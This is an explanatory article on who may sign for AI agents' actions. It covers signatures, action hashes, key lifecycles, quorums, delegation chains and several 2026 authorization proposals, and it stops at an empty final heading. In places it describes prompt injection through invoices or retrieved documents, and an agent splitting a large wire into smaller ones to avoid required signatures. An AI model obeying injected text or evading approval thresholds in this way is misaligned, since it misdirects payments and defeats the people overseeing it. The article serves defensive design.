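# Who may sign for an AI agent's actions: signing authority, key lifecycle and limits on delegation

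## Signed proposals, keys and delegation

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can produce text and use tools to act, for example to pay a bill, delete a database, release software or open an account to a new user. Signing authority is the power to approve such actions with a digital signature. When an organisation relies on signing authority, the agent cannot carry out these actions itself. It submits an execution proposal, a structured description of the intended action, which runs only if a party entitled to approve it has signed. Digital signatures are older than AI agents, and *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists electronic funds transfer and software distribution among their uses.

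Signing is one tool of access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent work on the problem and defines several terms that are often used loosely. Authority is all the resources a party may access and all the effects it may produce. A permission is one allowed operation. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that allows a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. A signature can record either a grant or an approval, and it is important to know which.

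### One invoice

Suppose a small firm lets an agent handle its bills, and an invoice for £1,840 arrives from a printing company. The agent, as initiator, writes a proposal that includes the payee, bank account, amount, invoice number, a serial number and an expiry date. The signer, here the office manager, compares the proposal with the invoice and signs it. The executor, here the payment system, checks the signature and that the manager may approve a bill of this size, then pays.

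This arrangement works only if every payment has to go through the executor. An agent that also holds the firm's banking password can ignore the manager. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, which means that every protected operation has to pass a check.

The manager's signature is a number that her software computes from the proposal and her private key, which she must keep secret. She can give the mathematically linked public key to anyone, since it lets them check her signatures but not sign in her name.

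The software usually signs a hash of the proposal's text rather than the text itself. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. NIST wants it to be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen beforehand, or two different inputs with the same hash. The hash of an execution proposal is its action hash. Changing £1,840 to £18,400, or altering one digit of the account number, changes the action hash.

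Write *m* for the proposal and *H* for the hash function. The manager's software computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)).

The executor receives a proposal *m′* together with *s*, computes *H*(*m′*) for itself, and runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*).

The check succeeds only if *m′* is the proposal the manager signed. The executor should compute the hash from the payment it is about to make. If it accepts a hash supplied by the agent, the check shows only that she once signed something.

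*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a system that signed the authorisation and the request as two separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid authorisation. The fix was a single signature over both. An authorization receipt, which ties an approval to one exact action, depends on the same kind of binding.

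### What a valid signature proves

A successful signature check proves only that the private key matching this public key signed these bytes. It does not establish several other things the firm would like to know.

A valid signature does not by itself prove who held the key. NIST calls the signer a "claimed signatory" until the verifier has some assurance of identity, and points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and attribute it to the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted certification authority signs a statement that binds a name to a public key. This helps, but the verifier must then rely on the authority's identity checks, and the certificate cannot reveal that someone has stolen a manager's laptop or has a copy of her key. If another party generated the key pair for her, that party knows the private key and could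 pose as her. Barker and Barker (2025), in NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management*, therefore prefer that signers generate their own keys. When a central facility generates keys for staff, a signature is decent evidence that the organisation signed but poor evidence of which employee did.

A manager with a valid certificate may still not be entitled to sign, for example because they have moved to another department or because the amount exceeds their £1,000 spending limit.

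The signature also doesn't show that she understood what she approved, because it covers bytes that her screen may not fully display. If the screen shows the payee's name and the amount but leaves out the account number, she can approve a payment to a thief, and her signature will still verify. Fatigue has a similar effect. Bucci and colleagues argue that people who must confirm every action, however trivial, will end up granting broad authority just to stop the interruptions. They reason from how people behave and do not measure the effect, but the way people click through cookie notices makes it plausible. A signature may still count as a commitment, much as ink on a contract does, but Barker and Barker warn that a legal finding of commitment depends on more than cryptography.

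Finally, the approval may no longer apply. Between signing and payment, the printer may withdraw the invoice, the manager may change her mind, or a second agent may pay the bill. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for valid credentials that keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended.

Deciding whether a signed payment is authorised involves three separate questions: whose key signed it, what the key's holder may approve, and whether the payment falls within those limits. A certificate helps establish whose key it is. A policy sets what the holder may approve, such as bills of up to £5,000 from suppliers on the firm's list. A person or program must then compare the payment with the policy, and the executor can do this only if it receives the amount, the payee and the list.

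A system can answer the questions about key and policy correctly and still lose the comparison. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues the agent a credential that permits it to send mail, full stop. The mail service validates the credential, quite correctly, and has no grounds for refusing a message to Bob. They state the missing condition as

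α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, ℰ gives the effects those controls allow, and α translates the effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Every effect the controls allow must therefore be one the user permitted, so delivery to Bob violates the condition. Software can check this in restricted settings if the policy language is simple enough, the translation covers every possible effect and the tools cannot bypass the controls. These conditions are hard to meet when another company runs and updates the tool.

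### The life of a key

A signing key has a beginning and an end, and each stage needs somebody to be responsible for it. In outline, and in slightly plainer words than Barker and Barker use:

- Generation: the owner, or a facility the owner trusts, creates the key pair.
- Enrolment: a registrar checks who the owner is and records the public key against that name and role.
- Use: the owner signs with the private key, and others verify with the public key, for a limited period.
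- Rotation: the owner brings in a new key while the service goes on working.
- Revocation: the owner or an administrator withdraws the key early and tells everyone who relies on it.
- Retirement: the owner destroys all copies of the private key, though the public key may survive to check old signatures.

Barker and Barker allow an organisation, a device or a process to own a key, often with a human sponsor who obtains and manages it. Under that definition, an agent could own a signing key. Whether it should also have the authority to approve payments is a separate policy question.

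After revoking a key, the firm also has to decide whether to trust documents already signed with it. If the manager resigns, the firm may reasonably honour everything she signed before her last day. If her key was stolen, the date on a document is little help, because the thief can write any date. In that case the guidance calls for a reliable timestamp, or physical protection of the signed document since before the theft.

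### More signers, and authority that travels

The firm may want more than one signature for larger sums. A quorum, or m-of-n rule, requires at least m of n listed signers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a thief with one stolen key cannot release the money, and the other two signers can still approve a payment when one director is on holiday. The protection is weaker than it looks if all the keys are on the same computer. Separation of duties means that whoever proposes an action may not approve it, so the agent may not sign its own proposals. This rule also fails if the agent can get access to the manager's key.

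A mandate is a signed statement that permits a limited range of later actions, such as paying one printer's bills of up to £2,000 each until the end of December. The manager who signs it has not seen the invoices it will cover, so she relies on the limits she wrote. A token is a credential that a system accepts as permission, usually from whoever presents it, so someone who steals a token can often use it.

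Signed approvals can also be replayed, meaning that someone uses a valid approval a second time or in a setting the signer did not approve. Someone who copies the manager's signed proposal can submit it again later, and the signature will still verify because the bytes are the same. The proposal therefore carries a serial number and an expiry date, and the executor must keep a record of what it has already paid.

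Suppose the invoice agent passes some of its work to a second agent, which matches invoices to orders, and the second agent calls a third to schedule payments. The sequence of grants from the manager down to the last agent is a delegation chain. Bucci and colleagues state the basic rule that a delegate may pass on all the authority it holds, but no more. Designers try to enforce this rule through attenuation, the narrowing of authority at each step. Bucci and colleagues also count a ban on onward delegation as a failure, since delegates who cannot hand over a small piece of authority tend to share their whole credential.

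### Why agents strain older arrangements

Much of this would also apply to ordinary software, such as a payroll program. According to Zhou and Zhang, an agent differs in how it arrives at its next step. In a conventional distributed system, programmers fix in code which component calls which, and they keep that logic apart from untrusted data. An agent works out its steps as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. They identify three difficulties that follow from this. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, which show how authorisation can fail but don't measure how often it does.

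The user grants authority before the agent's plan is complete. In Zhou and Zhang's running example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It could process the records on the firm's own machines, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both routes produce a good enough report. If the permission system starts from the hosted plan, it will find that the plan needs every permission it asks for, and nobody will notice that a less intrusive plan needed fewer. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look among adequate plans for a plan π such that A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent already has. The agent should ask for more only if it finds no such plan. It may have to explore before it can compare plans, so they also suggest authorising a limited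 exploration first and the chosen plan afterwards. A human signer may also miss a less intrusive plan, because she sees the proposal after the agent has chosen and can't compare the alternatives unless somebody designed the proposal to list them.

Retrieved text can influence an agent without having any authority over it. The invoice agent has to read invoices, but an invoice can include a line announcing that the printer has changed banks. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that settles a choice within a grant from a request to widen the grant. A trusted directory that gives Alice's address is evidence. A retrieved document that asks the agent to copy in Bob is a request for wider disclosure, but the agent receives both as text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an agent will read. Restricting the form of the answer does not prevent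 the problem. If the question is whether a draft may leave the company, a source limited to "yes" or "no" can still release the draft, so the system has to check that the source is entitled to answer. Signatures help because text in an invoice cannot produce the manager's signature. However, that text can change the account number in the proposal she receives, so the protection depends on her noticing the change before she signs.

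Delegated work can continue after its approval has ended. A second agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan, and stored results may remain available after access to their source is lost. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A timeout causes a similar problem, because if the payment system does not respond, the first payment may or may not have gone through. The manager can revoke the grant to block a second attempt, but she still does not know whether the first payment went through, and revocation does not return the money.

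Engineers usually handle retries by giving each operation a fixed identifier, so that the service can recognise a repeat and not perform it again. Zhou and Zhang object that an agent may respond to a timeout by rethinking the task. It may split the payment in two, change a detail or switch to another tool, and the new attempt will not carry the old identifier. The objection seems right wherever an agent has several ways to achieve the same effect. It is weaker where all payments must go through one executor that tracks the total paid against each invoice, whatever identifier the agent gives the attempt.

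## An approver signs one exact action

The office manager could simply sign the £1,840 invoice because the firm trusted everyone who handled the proposal before it reached her. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) specifies what a signed approval needs when that trust is missing. Schrock's design, the EMILIA Protocol, produces an authorization receipt, a file showing that one exact action was approved with a particular key before it ran. An outsider can check the file later without contacting anyone. The design responds to a kind of fraud that login controls miss. If a criminal poses as a supplier and persuades an employee to change the supplier's bank details, the change is wrong even though the employee has logged in properly and has permission to edit supplier records.

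One company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., is still developing the protocol. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Revision 11 appeared on 9 August 2026. Revision 12 followed a week later and mainly added limits on what an old receipt can establish after a key theft. The IETF (2026) mailing-list archive shows Schrock presenting the protocol to the security dispatch group in June and exchanging messages with Eric Rescorla and Justin Kintzele. In August the IETF still listed Schrock's draft as an individual document, with no publication stream and no responsible area director. In September the IETF working group on transparency logs opened an adoption call for a different receipt format. Another Internet-Draft, *SD Succession Receipts* (2026),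 cites EMILIA receipts as compatible with its own, which is some recognition but not a deployment. In *Pilot EMILIA in a High-Risk Workflow*, the company advertises for a small number of customers to try the protocol as partners.

### From a wire transfer to a hash

In Schrock's example, an agent called agent-recon-7 requests permission on 9 June 2026 to release a wire transfer of $2,400,000. Version 12 of the company's policy on wires over $100,000 requires two approvals, and the approvers have 15 minutes.

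The agent's proposal is a short document in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It gives the kind of action, the system and wire number, the amount and currency, the beneficiary's account, the agent's name, the policy version and the time of the request. Programs can write the same JSON in many ways, for instance by reordering the fields or adding spaces, and each way gives a different hash. The software therefore first puts the proposal *A* into a canonical form, with one prescribed order, spacing and number format, and then computes the action hash

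*a* = SHA-256(JCS(*A*)).

JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, is an existing specification, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. As with the invoice, software that receives a request must compute the hash itself.

Strict rules about form also prevent a less obvious problem, in which two programs read the same proposal differently. Suppose a proposal contains the amount twice, first as 2,400 and then as 2,400,000. JSON programs differ in which value they keep, so the approver's phone could show the small sum while the bank paid the large one. Schrock requires software to reject repeated field names, along with malformed characters, fractional or very large numbers, and documents nested more than 64 levels deep. The ban on fractions is presumably why the example gives the amount as text rather than as a number.

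The beneficiary's account appears only as a salted hash, which is a hash of the account number mixed with a random value so that nobody can recover the number by trying every possibility. The bank can recompute this hash and notice a substituted account, but a person who has to check the payee on a screen can't read it.

### What each approver signs

The approvers do not sign the action hash alone. The operator, the party that runs the approval service and passes requests around, builds a second document for each of them, called an authorization context. If *Cᵢ* is the context for approver *i* and *kᵢ* is that approver's private key, then the signature is

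*sᵢ* = Sign(*kᵢ*, SHA-256(JCS(*Cᵢ*))).

The context contains *a*, so the signature covers the wire. It also covers the circumstances in which the approval counts. The first approver in the example is Jordan Chen, and Chen's context has these fields:

| Signed field | In the example | Attack it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Fingerprint of this wire | Using the approval for a larger amount or another account |
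| Policy hash | Fingerprint of version 12 of the policy | Using an approval given under an older, looser rule |
| Initiator | agent-recon-7 | The agent approving its own wire |
| Audience | Address of the payments service | Taking the approval to another system that would accept it |
| Approver, slot and number required | Chen, slot 1, two approvals | Counting one approver twice, or treating one approval as enough |
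| Nonce | Random number for Chen's context alone | Reusing Chen's signature |
| Authorization instance | Random number common to both contexts | Combining signatures from separate attempts |
| Issue and expiry times | 17:21:05 and 17:36:05 | Holding an approval back until circumstances change |
| Display hash (optional) | Fingerprint of what the screen should show | Showing Chen a different payment |
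| Previous receipt hash | Fingerprint of the log's latest receipt | Quietly rewriting earlier entries |

The authorization instance lets the executor reject approvals taken from separate attempts at the same action. Suppose the operator opens two attempts at the same wire within a few minutes. Chen signs the first but, after a worrying call from the bank, ignores the second. The other approver ignores the first and signs the second. Neither attempt has two approvals, but a dishonest operator holds two valid signatures over the same action hash. The executor can refuse the combination because the authorization instances differ. An operator that could choose the instance number would give both attempts the same one, so Schrock has the payment service, or another component that the service trusts, issue and record the number.

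The executor must apply the policy in force when the payment is due, which may be newer than the version identified by the policy hash. If the company has moved to version 13 since Chen signed, the signature no longer counts.

The context may also include the agent's reason for asking. The agent picks one of six categories, such as irreversibility, novelty or the size of the sum, and may add a comment of up to 280 characters. The comment is risky to show an approver because an attacker who has taken over the agent through prompt injection can write it. Signing software must therefore show it as plain text, marked as an unverified claim, and no policy may relax its requirements because of what the agent wrote. Both approvers must receive the same reason, because otherwise an operator could give each of them whichever reason they would find most persuasive. This safeguard is weaker than the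 others because older verification software does not check whether the reasons match, and the signatures remain valid even if they differ.

### Keys that the agent and the operator do not hold

The initiator may not fill any approver slot, and no approver may fill two. The executor also has to check the approvers against the set that its own policy selects for this transaction. Otherwise, an agent could present two valid signatures from employees who aren't authorized to approve wires.

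The operator must not hold an approver's key. Schrock recommends that Chen's phone or security key generate and keep the private key, and sign only after Chen provides a fingerprint or PIN. The device does this through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. In a normal WebAuthn login, the website sends a random challenge for the device to sign. Here the challenge is the hash of Chen's context, so Chen's signature approves this wire instead of opening a session. Schrock also permits keys held in ordinary software where such a device is impractical. In some existing systems, the operator signs on the approver's behalf. Receipts from those systems must have a label, because they prove only that the operator claims the approver approved.

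An operator without approver keys can still block requests or fail to deliver them. It can also show Chen a misleading screen and collect a genuine signature. If it controls the directory of approvers, it can register its own key under Chen's name, so it matters a great deal who enters approvers. Schrock therefore makes the narrower claim that the operator cannot forge an approver's signature. Whether the operator can obtain an unauthorised approval depends on controls over the screen and the directory.

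The ban on self-approval does not stop two employees from colluding, one person from controlling two registered identities, or somebody from threatening an approver. The receipt will at least show which registered keys signed.

### Binding the screen to the signature

Schrock treats a misleading screen as the most serious risk in the protocol. Chen signs a hash, which nobody can read, so the signing software must build its display from the same proposal that the action hash covers, not from a description that someone else supplies. For high-value policies, the company must also register the display template with the policy, so that the policy hash covers it. Above a threshold the company sets, a second channel that the operator did not write must also show Chen the amount and the payee.

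Through revision 9, the draft claimed that a receipt proved that the display was faithful. Arun Thallapelly, who has written a related draft on signed action tokens, observed that nobody could check the display afterwards unless the evidence included the text the software had prepared. Revision 10 withdrew the claim and added an optional display binding, which is the clearest case of outside criticism changing the design.

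When the binding is used, the signing software prepares the text for the wire and puts a hash of that text into the context before Chen signs, so Chen's signature also covers the text. In one variant, a verifier later regenerates the text from the proposal and checks that the hashes match. It also checks the signing software's signature, using a key it already trusts. The verifier rejects the display evidence if the record is missing, doesn't match the wire, or comes from software the verifier has no reason to trust.

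The verifier learns from a match which text the software prepared. Malware on the phone could still have changed what the screen showed, and Chen may not have read it. In the draft's example, the account is a salted hash, so a display built only from the proposal would show Chen a string that nobody can compare with an invoice. The second channel would have to supply the real account number.

### Spending an approval once

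Chen signs at 17:24:40, about three and a half minutes after the request. Once the second signature is in, the executor receives a bundle containing the proposal, both contexts, both signatures and proof that the keys belong to registered approvers.

The executor recomputes the hashes, verifies the signatures and checks its own clock. It confirms that the signed address and policy are its own, that the approvers are the ones it would have selected, and that the authorization instance is the number registered for this attempt. The result is satisfied, refused or indeterminate. It is indeterminate when the executor can't get something it needs, such as the current list of revoked keys, and an indeterminate result never counts as a pass. A satisfied result is only evidence of approval, and the payment service decides separately whether to pay.

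To prevent replay, the executor checks that the approval is unused and marks it as used in one atomic step, which nothing can interrupt or split. If these were separate steps, two copies of the bundle that arrived together could both pass the check. In the example, the executor marks the approval as used at 17:25:02. This puts the attempt in a final state, as a refusal or the end of the 15 minutes would have, and nobody can reopen it.

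This protection works only if the executor keeps a single record of used numbers. If a bank runs two payment servers at the same address with separate records, each server can accept the bundle once. The specification is also inconsistent about which number the executor marks as used. Its current rules require the authorization instance, but the sample receipt still shows Chen's individual nonce.

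The operator then assembles the receipt and adds it to a log as entry 88,412. The log is a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one root hash depends on every entry. The log's keeper signs that root. To prove that the receipt is among 90,210 entries, the operator needs to include only the signed root and the neighbouring hashes on the way up to it, at most 17 in a balanced tree. An auditor can repeat the calculation years later without access to the log. But a dishonest keeper could sign the roots of two different trees and show them to different people. An auditor working alone would not notice, so Schrock recommends that independent witnesses compare the signed roots.

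### Where the check runs

None of this protects the company if money can move without a verified bundle. In the strongest deployment, the payment system itself verifies the bundle and blocks any payment without a valid one, so anyone who wants to avoid the check has to control the payment system.

A company can instead put a separate program, called middleware, between the agent and the banking credential. The middleware uses the credential only after checking the bundle. This protects well against a confused or prompt-injected agent, because the agent never holds the credential. It does not stop an administrator who can change the middleware's code. It also does not stop someone who steals the credential, because the bank accepts the credential on its own and does not know that the company wanted two signatures.

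The stronger arrangement is harder to get because it requires the provider's agreement. A company can install middleware by itself, but it can't add a signature check to its bank's payment system or a cloud provider's delete command. Many early users would probably have to settle for middleware, or for Schrock's weakest class, in which actions run regardless and receipts serve only for audit. Schrock forbids vendors to advertise a stronger kind of deployment than the one they provide. He also wants every receipt to state which kind produced it, though the reference implementation does not yet write that field.

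### What a receipt cannot prove

An offline check verifies the receipt as of the time of the payment, so the receipt still verifies if the company revokes Chen's key an hour after the wire. If a thief may have backdated a signature, the verifier needs an independent timestamp or an earlier signed log root. Without either, revision 12 requires the verifier to report the result as indeterminate.

As with a certificate, the receipt depends on someone else to connect Chen's key to a human being, in this case whoever runs the directory. In the July revision, Schrock wrote that a receipt binds a named, accountable human to an action. The August abstract refers only to an enrolled key, which is more accurate, but in a comparison with other standards Schrock still describes a receipt as a statement that a named person approved.

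A receipt records that one executor used up the approval. It cannot show that the wire transfer was lawful or sensible, or that the money arrived. Another executor with a separate record may have used the same approval, and no offline check would reveal it.

### What the formal models check

EMILIA Protocol reports on its website formal models with 26 theorems in TLA+ and 35 facts and 15 assertions in Alloy, and runs them whenever developers submit new code. TLA+ describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps, so that a tool can search for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. Alloy searches for counterexamples in small versions of a structure. The numbers are less impressive than they sound, because the 35 facts are the modeller's assumptions and Alloy tests only the 15 assertions.

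These models cover an approval from request to payment. Schrock reports that, within the modelled system, nobody can replay an approval, approve their own request, pay on a partial quorum or skip a step. In a further Alloy model, no person or key can fill two slots. The models leave out the WebAuthn challenge, the directory of approvers and the log's signed roots.

Schrock also uses Tamarin, a tool that analyses cryptographic protocols in the presence of an attacker. The Tamarin model combines two approvals, revocation, single use and execution, and ten stated properties hold in it. Schrock then removes one safeguard in each of two separate versions of the model, and Tamarin finds an attack on both. Without single use, an attacker can replay the same receipt. If the executor doesn't have to rely on one exact version of the registry of authority, an attacker can exploit an outdated version.

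The model makes large assumptions, as is usual in this kind of work. It treats signatures as unbreakable and does not cover errors in reading JSON, mistaken amounts, wrong clocks, colluding approvers or a bank that pays twice. A separate Tamarin model covers only the case where both of two approvers must sign, which fits the wire transfer but not a rule requiring three of five directors.

The models also don't show that the software follows the specification. Reference verifiers in three programming languages agree with one another, but all three come from one repository and could contain the same misreading of the specification. A separate author's verifier passed 164 test cases on 11 July 2026, but Schrock had not yet defined the bundle that an executor checks before paying. The check of that bundle has one implementation and 27 test cases, all from the same repository as the reference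 verifiers. EMILIA Protocol's *Break the Ceremony* invites attacks and promises to publish every confirmed break within seven days, but it excludes social engineering, so it won't test whether someone can talk Chen into signing.

### Signing only the risky actions

The main objection to requiring a signature for each action is that it does not scale. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, and Schrock expects that people asked to sign them all would approve without looking.

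The draft requires signatures only for rare, high-risk actions and relies on spending thresholds, lists of permitted payees and limits on the rate of payments to handle the rest. Schrock also advises companies to watch for approvers who sign within a second or two or never refuse anything, because they are probably not reading. With the approvers' prior consent, companies can also run drills in which the screen does not match the proposal, and count how many people notice.

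This answers the simple form of the objection. A company that sends ten wires a day above 100,000 dollars needs twenty signatures, which is tolerable. But the restriction also gives an agent a way to avoid signatures. It can split 2,400,000 dollars into 25 wires of 96,000 dollars each, and under a rule that checks one wire at a time, none of them needs approval. Only a rule that adds up the payments would catch this, and the company's policy has to supply that rule because the receipt does not.

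Other actions are harder to classify by risk than payments. A wire transfer has an amount, but the risk of deleting a storage volume depends on what it contains and whether a backup exists. Someone has to classify the deletion before the agent attempts it, and if they wrongly rate it low-risk, nobody is asked to sign.

The short expiry time means that two approvers must be available within 15 minutes. An agent that works through the night must therefore wait until morning or have a longer window, which gives an attacker more time to use a signed approval. A company with many medium-sized payments may well prefer to sign a range of them in advance, but it would then lose the assurance that an approver saw each one.

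## How an organisation decides who may sign

In the wire-transfer example, the payments service accepted Jordan Chen's signature because its directory listed Chen's key. A key gives its holder no authority until somebody decides that the holder may approve payments of a certain kind and size, and records that decision where the executor can find it. Schrock leaves the decision to the company. Two other proposals from 2026 describe how to record it. In one, a person or institution signs a separate statement of permissions for each agent. In the other, an organisation keeps a single record of everyone who may act for it, and the payment system checks that record whenever it relies on someone's authority.

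### A signed mandate for each agent

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, takes the first approach. The name comes from Italian civil law, in which a mandate lets one party act in the name and on behalf of another. Racioppi wants lawyers and auditors to be able to read the document, as well as engineers. A mandate is

*M* = (*id*, *P*, *A*, Σ, Γ, *V*, *D*, σ_P).

Here *id* is the mandate's number, *P* is the principal who gives the authority, and *A* is the agent, which Racioppi identifies by its key pair, deployment and model version. Σ lists what the agent may do. Γ sets conditions such as working hours and a declared purpose, *V* sets the period of validity, and *D* states whether the agent may delegate. σ_P is the principal's signature over all the other fields.

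Each grant in Σ has four parts, *g* = (τ, Π, κ, *q*). For the invoice agent, τ could be the bank's payment tool, and Π could be a maximum of £2,000 and a list of payees. The oversight class κ has three possible values, which determine whether the payment runs automatically, waits for a human to confirm it, or never runs. The last part, *q*, could be a total of £20,000 for the quarter. Π allows only simple conditions, such as a numeric range or a fixed list, so that anyone can explain a decision in a line or two. A firm cannot write a condition such as "the invoice is genuine".

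The principal may be a person, an organisation or a role within one, and proves its identity with a credential recognised under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and signatures. Under eIDAS, a person uses a signature and an organisation uses a seal. A qualified signature, which must meet the regulation's strictest requirements, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A seal shows that a document came from the organisation but does not identify the employee who applied it, so the organisation needs its own rule on who may use it.

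A proxy, a program placed between the agent and its tools, enforces the mandate. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, which gives complete mediation as long as the agent has no other route to the bank. For each call, the proxy makes these checks:

1. It verifies every signature in the delegation chain, and that each mandate is no broader than the one above it.
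2. It checks the period of validity and the conditions in Γ.
3. It matches the tool against the grants.
4. It tests the details of the call, such as the amount and the payee.
5. It checks that the quota has not run out.
6. It applies the oversight class.

The proxy refuses the call if any of the first five checks fails for every grant, or if its list of revoked mandates is too old. It doesn't use a language model to decide, so text in an invoice cannot make it allow a call that these rules refuse.

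The rule is flawed because it permits a call whenever at least one matching grant is automatic, even if another forbids the call. Suppose the firm lets the agent pay any listed supplier up to £2,000, then adds a grant that forbids payments to one of those suppliers during a dispute. The older grant still matches, so the payment goes through. Racioppi could fix this by letting prohibitions override permissions.

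A more serious gap for a firm choosing its signers is that the mandate has no field for who must confirm a call. The proxy sends the call to an oversight console, which shows it beside the relevant clause of the mandate. This display is better than raw code, but the firm must decide separately who may use the console.

The system is still under construction, so Racioppi reports no results, but the paper sets out what he plans to measure. For automatic decisions, the added delay should be no more than 5 per cent of a tool's typical running time in at least 95 per cent of calls. Every call that reaches a tool should appear in the log, even when the proxy restarts or the decision service fails. He also plans to measure how long people take to confirm a call, how often they give up, and how many of a firm's real rules the simple conditions can express. The last two measures matter most, because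 a fast proxy is little use if firms can't write their policies in it or staff abandon the console.

Racioppi also concedes that no court has settled whether a signed mandate for an AI agent counts as a legal act of delegation. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on a 2026 conference, notes that delegation law developed around estate agents and other human representatives.

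### One record for the whole organisation

The proxy can verify that a finance controller signed a mandate, but the published rule includes no check that the controller was entitled to grant those powers. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, address this problem with the ChainIT Authority Protocol. All five are executives of ChainIT, which offers identity and payment products. They point out that the problem is older than AI agents, because a finance director's credential is still authentic after the company amends her delegation.

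Their design keeps three records apart:

| Record | Main contents | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority record | Who may act, role, purpose, limits, dates, quorum and separation of duties, terms of amendment and revocation | Who has authority within the organisation |
| Agent registration | Responsible person or role, deployment, software identity, permitted tools, risk class, public key | What the agent is |
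| Agent grant | Who granted it, version of the authority record, purpose, payees, payment methods, limits, dates, whether the agent may delegate | What the agent may do |

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay the printer £1,840. The service first identifies the agent and checks its registration. It then looks up the authority record, the agent's grant and outside evidence such as a sanctions check. A rules engine evaluates a list of true-or-false conditions, and the firm's settings map the results to an outcome, such as allowing the payment, holding it or asking for human approval. If the payment may go ahead, the service reserves the amount against the agent's limit and issues a credential that is valid only for this transaction and is used up when the payment system pays.

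The agent can pay bills within its grant without asking anyone. A person must approve the exact transaction, using a fingerprint or another biometric check, if it involves a new payee, a changed account, a larger sum or an irreversible payment method.

The two designs differ most when the person who granted the authority loses it. A mandate under Racioppi's scheme stays valid until its end date unless the principal or a supervisor signs a revocation citing its number. A grant under the Authority Protocol depends on the current state of the authority record, so one amendment can stop every agent that relied on the departed controller. If the firm accepts a recently stored status for low-risk payments and requires a live lookup only for risky ones, a small payment could still pass shortly after the controller's authority ends.

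A central record also creates a new target, because anyone who can amend it can make anyone a signer, including themselves. Blackburn and colleagues include the terms of amendment in their definition of the record but do not specify who must sign an amendment. A sensible minimum is to require as many signatures for an amendment as for the largest payment the record allows. Otherwise, an administrator who could not release £1 million alone could register two keys of her own and use them to release it.

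The evidence for the protocol consists of a specification and an illustrative scenario, both based largely on ChainIT's own platform and patent material. The paper has no section evaluating the system in use, and it describes the payment platform as "intended" to enforce the final credential. It explains the problem persuasively, but people outside the company don't yet have reason to believe that the product solves it.

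### A finance controller from appointment to departure

Both designs rely on someone to link a key to the right person and to remove that link later. Suppose a firm appoints Nadia Rahman as finance controller from 1 February 2027. The steps below follow normal practice for keys that can move large sums, but Rahman, the dates and the limits are fictional.

The board first signs a decision allowing Rahman to approve supplier payments of up to £25,000 alone and up to £100,000 with a second signer. The registrar who enrols her key has no power to set or change those limits.

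The registrar then meets Rahman and checks her face against her passport and her name against the board's decision. The passport proves that she is Nadia Rahman, but not that the board appointed her. If the registrar relied on an email from "the finance office" to confirm the appointment, a thief could send one naming themselves and turn up with their own genuine passport.

Rahman receives a small hardware security key with a PIN. Like Chen's device, it creates and keeps her private key. Many such devices provide an attestation, which is a statement, signed with a manufacturer's key, that the new key is held in this type of hardware. Without an attestation, the registrar would have to take Rahman's word that her private key isn't in a file on her laptop.

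Rahman must also prove that she holds the private key. The registrar's computer sends a fresh random number *r*, her device returns *s* = Sign(private key, *r*), and the computer runs Verify(public key, *r*, *s*). If the registrar skipped this step, Rahman could submit a colleague's public key, which anyone can copy. She could not sign with it, but the directory would attribute the colleague's signatures to her. The colleague might then provide both signatures for a two-person approval, unless the executor also rejected duplicate keys.

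The registrar enters the public key, the role and the limits in the authority record, and a second employee compares the entry with the board's decision. The limits are better kept there than in Rahman's certificate, because limits change more often than names and each change would otherwise require a new certificate. Her entry expires after a year, so the board has to renew it deliberately. Rahman also enrols a spare device with its own key, since she can't copy the key on the first device.

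When Rahman goes on holiday in August, the firm gives her deputy, Tom Ellis, his own entry for three weeks, with his own key and a limit of £10,000. If she left him her device and PIN instead, the log would show her approving payments that he had approved. If Ellis is normally the second signer for large payments, somebody else has to take that role while he stands in for Rahman. Otherwise he would count twice or, with an executor as strict as Schrock's, the payments would wait for Rahman to return.

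The following year Rahman becomes head of procurement. This is easier to mishandle than a resignation, because she is still an employee and nobody starts the leavers' checklist. Her new post lets her add suppliers, so if she also keeps the controller's limits, she can invent a supplier and approve its invoices. Apostolu, writing for the identity company Okta in *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, observes that security teams may have to combine logs from several systems to find out whether someone kept access after changing posts.

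The firm therefore ends Rahman's entry as controller when her successor's begins. Her key can remain valid for procurement documents. The successor reviews the mandates Rahman signed for agents and the proposals she signed that the payment system has not yet executed, and decides which to sign again and which to cancel. When Rahman leaves the firm, an administrator revokes the key itself and collects both devices.

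### Credentials for agents

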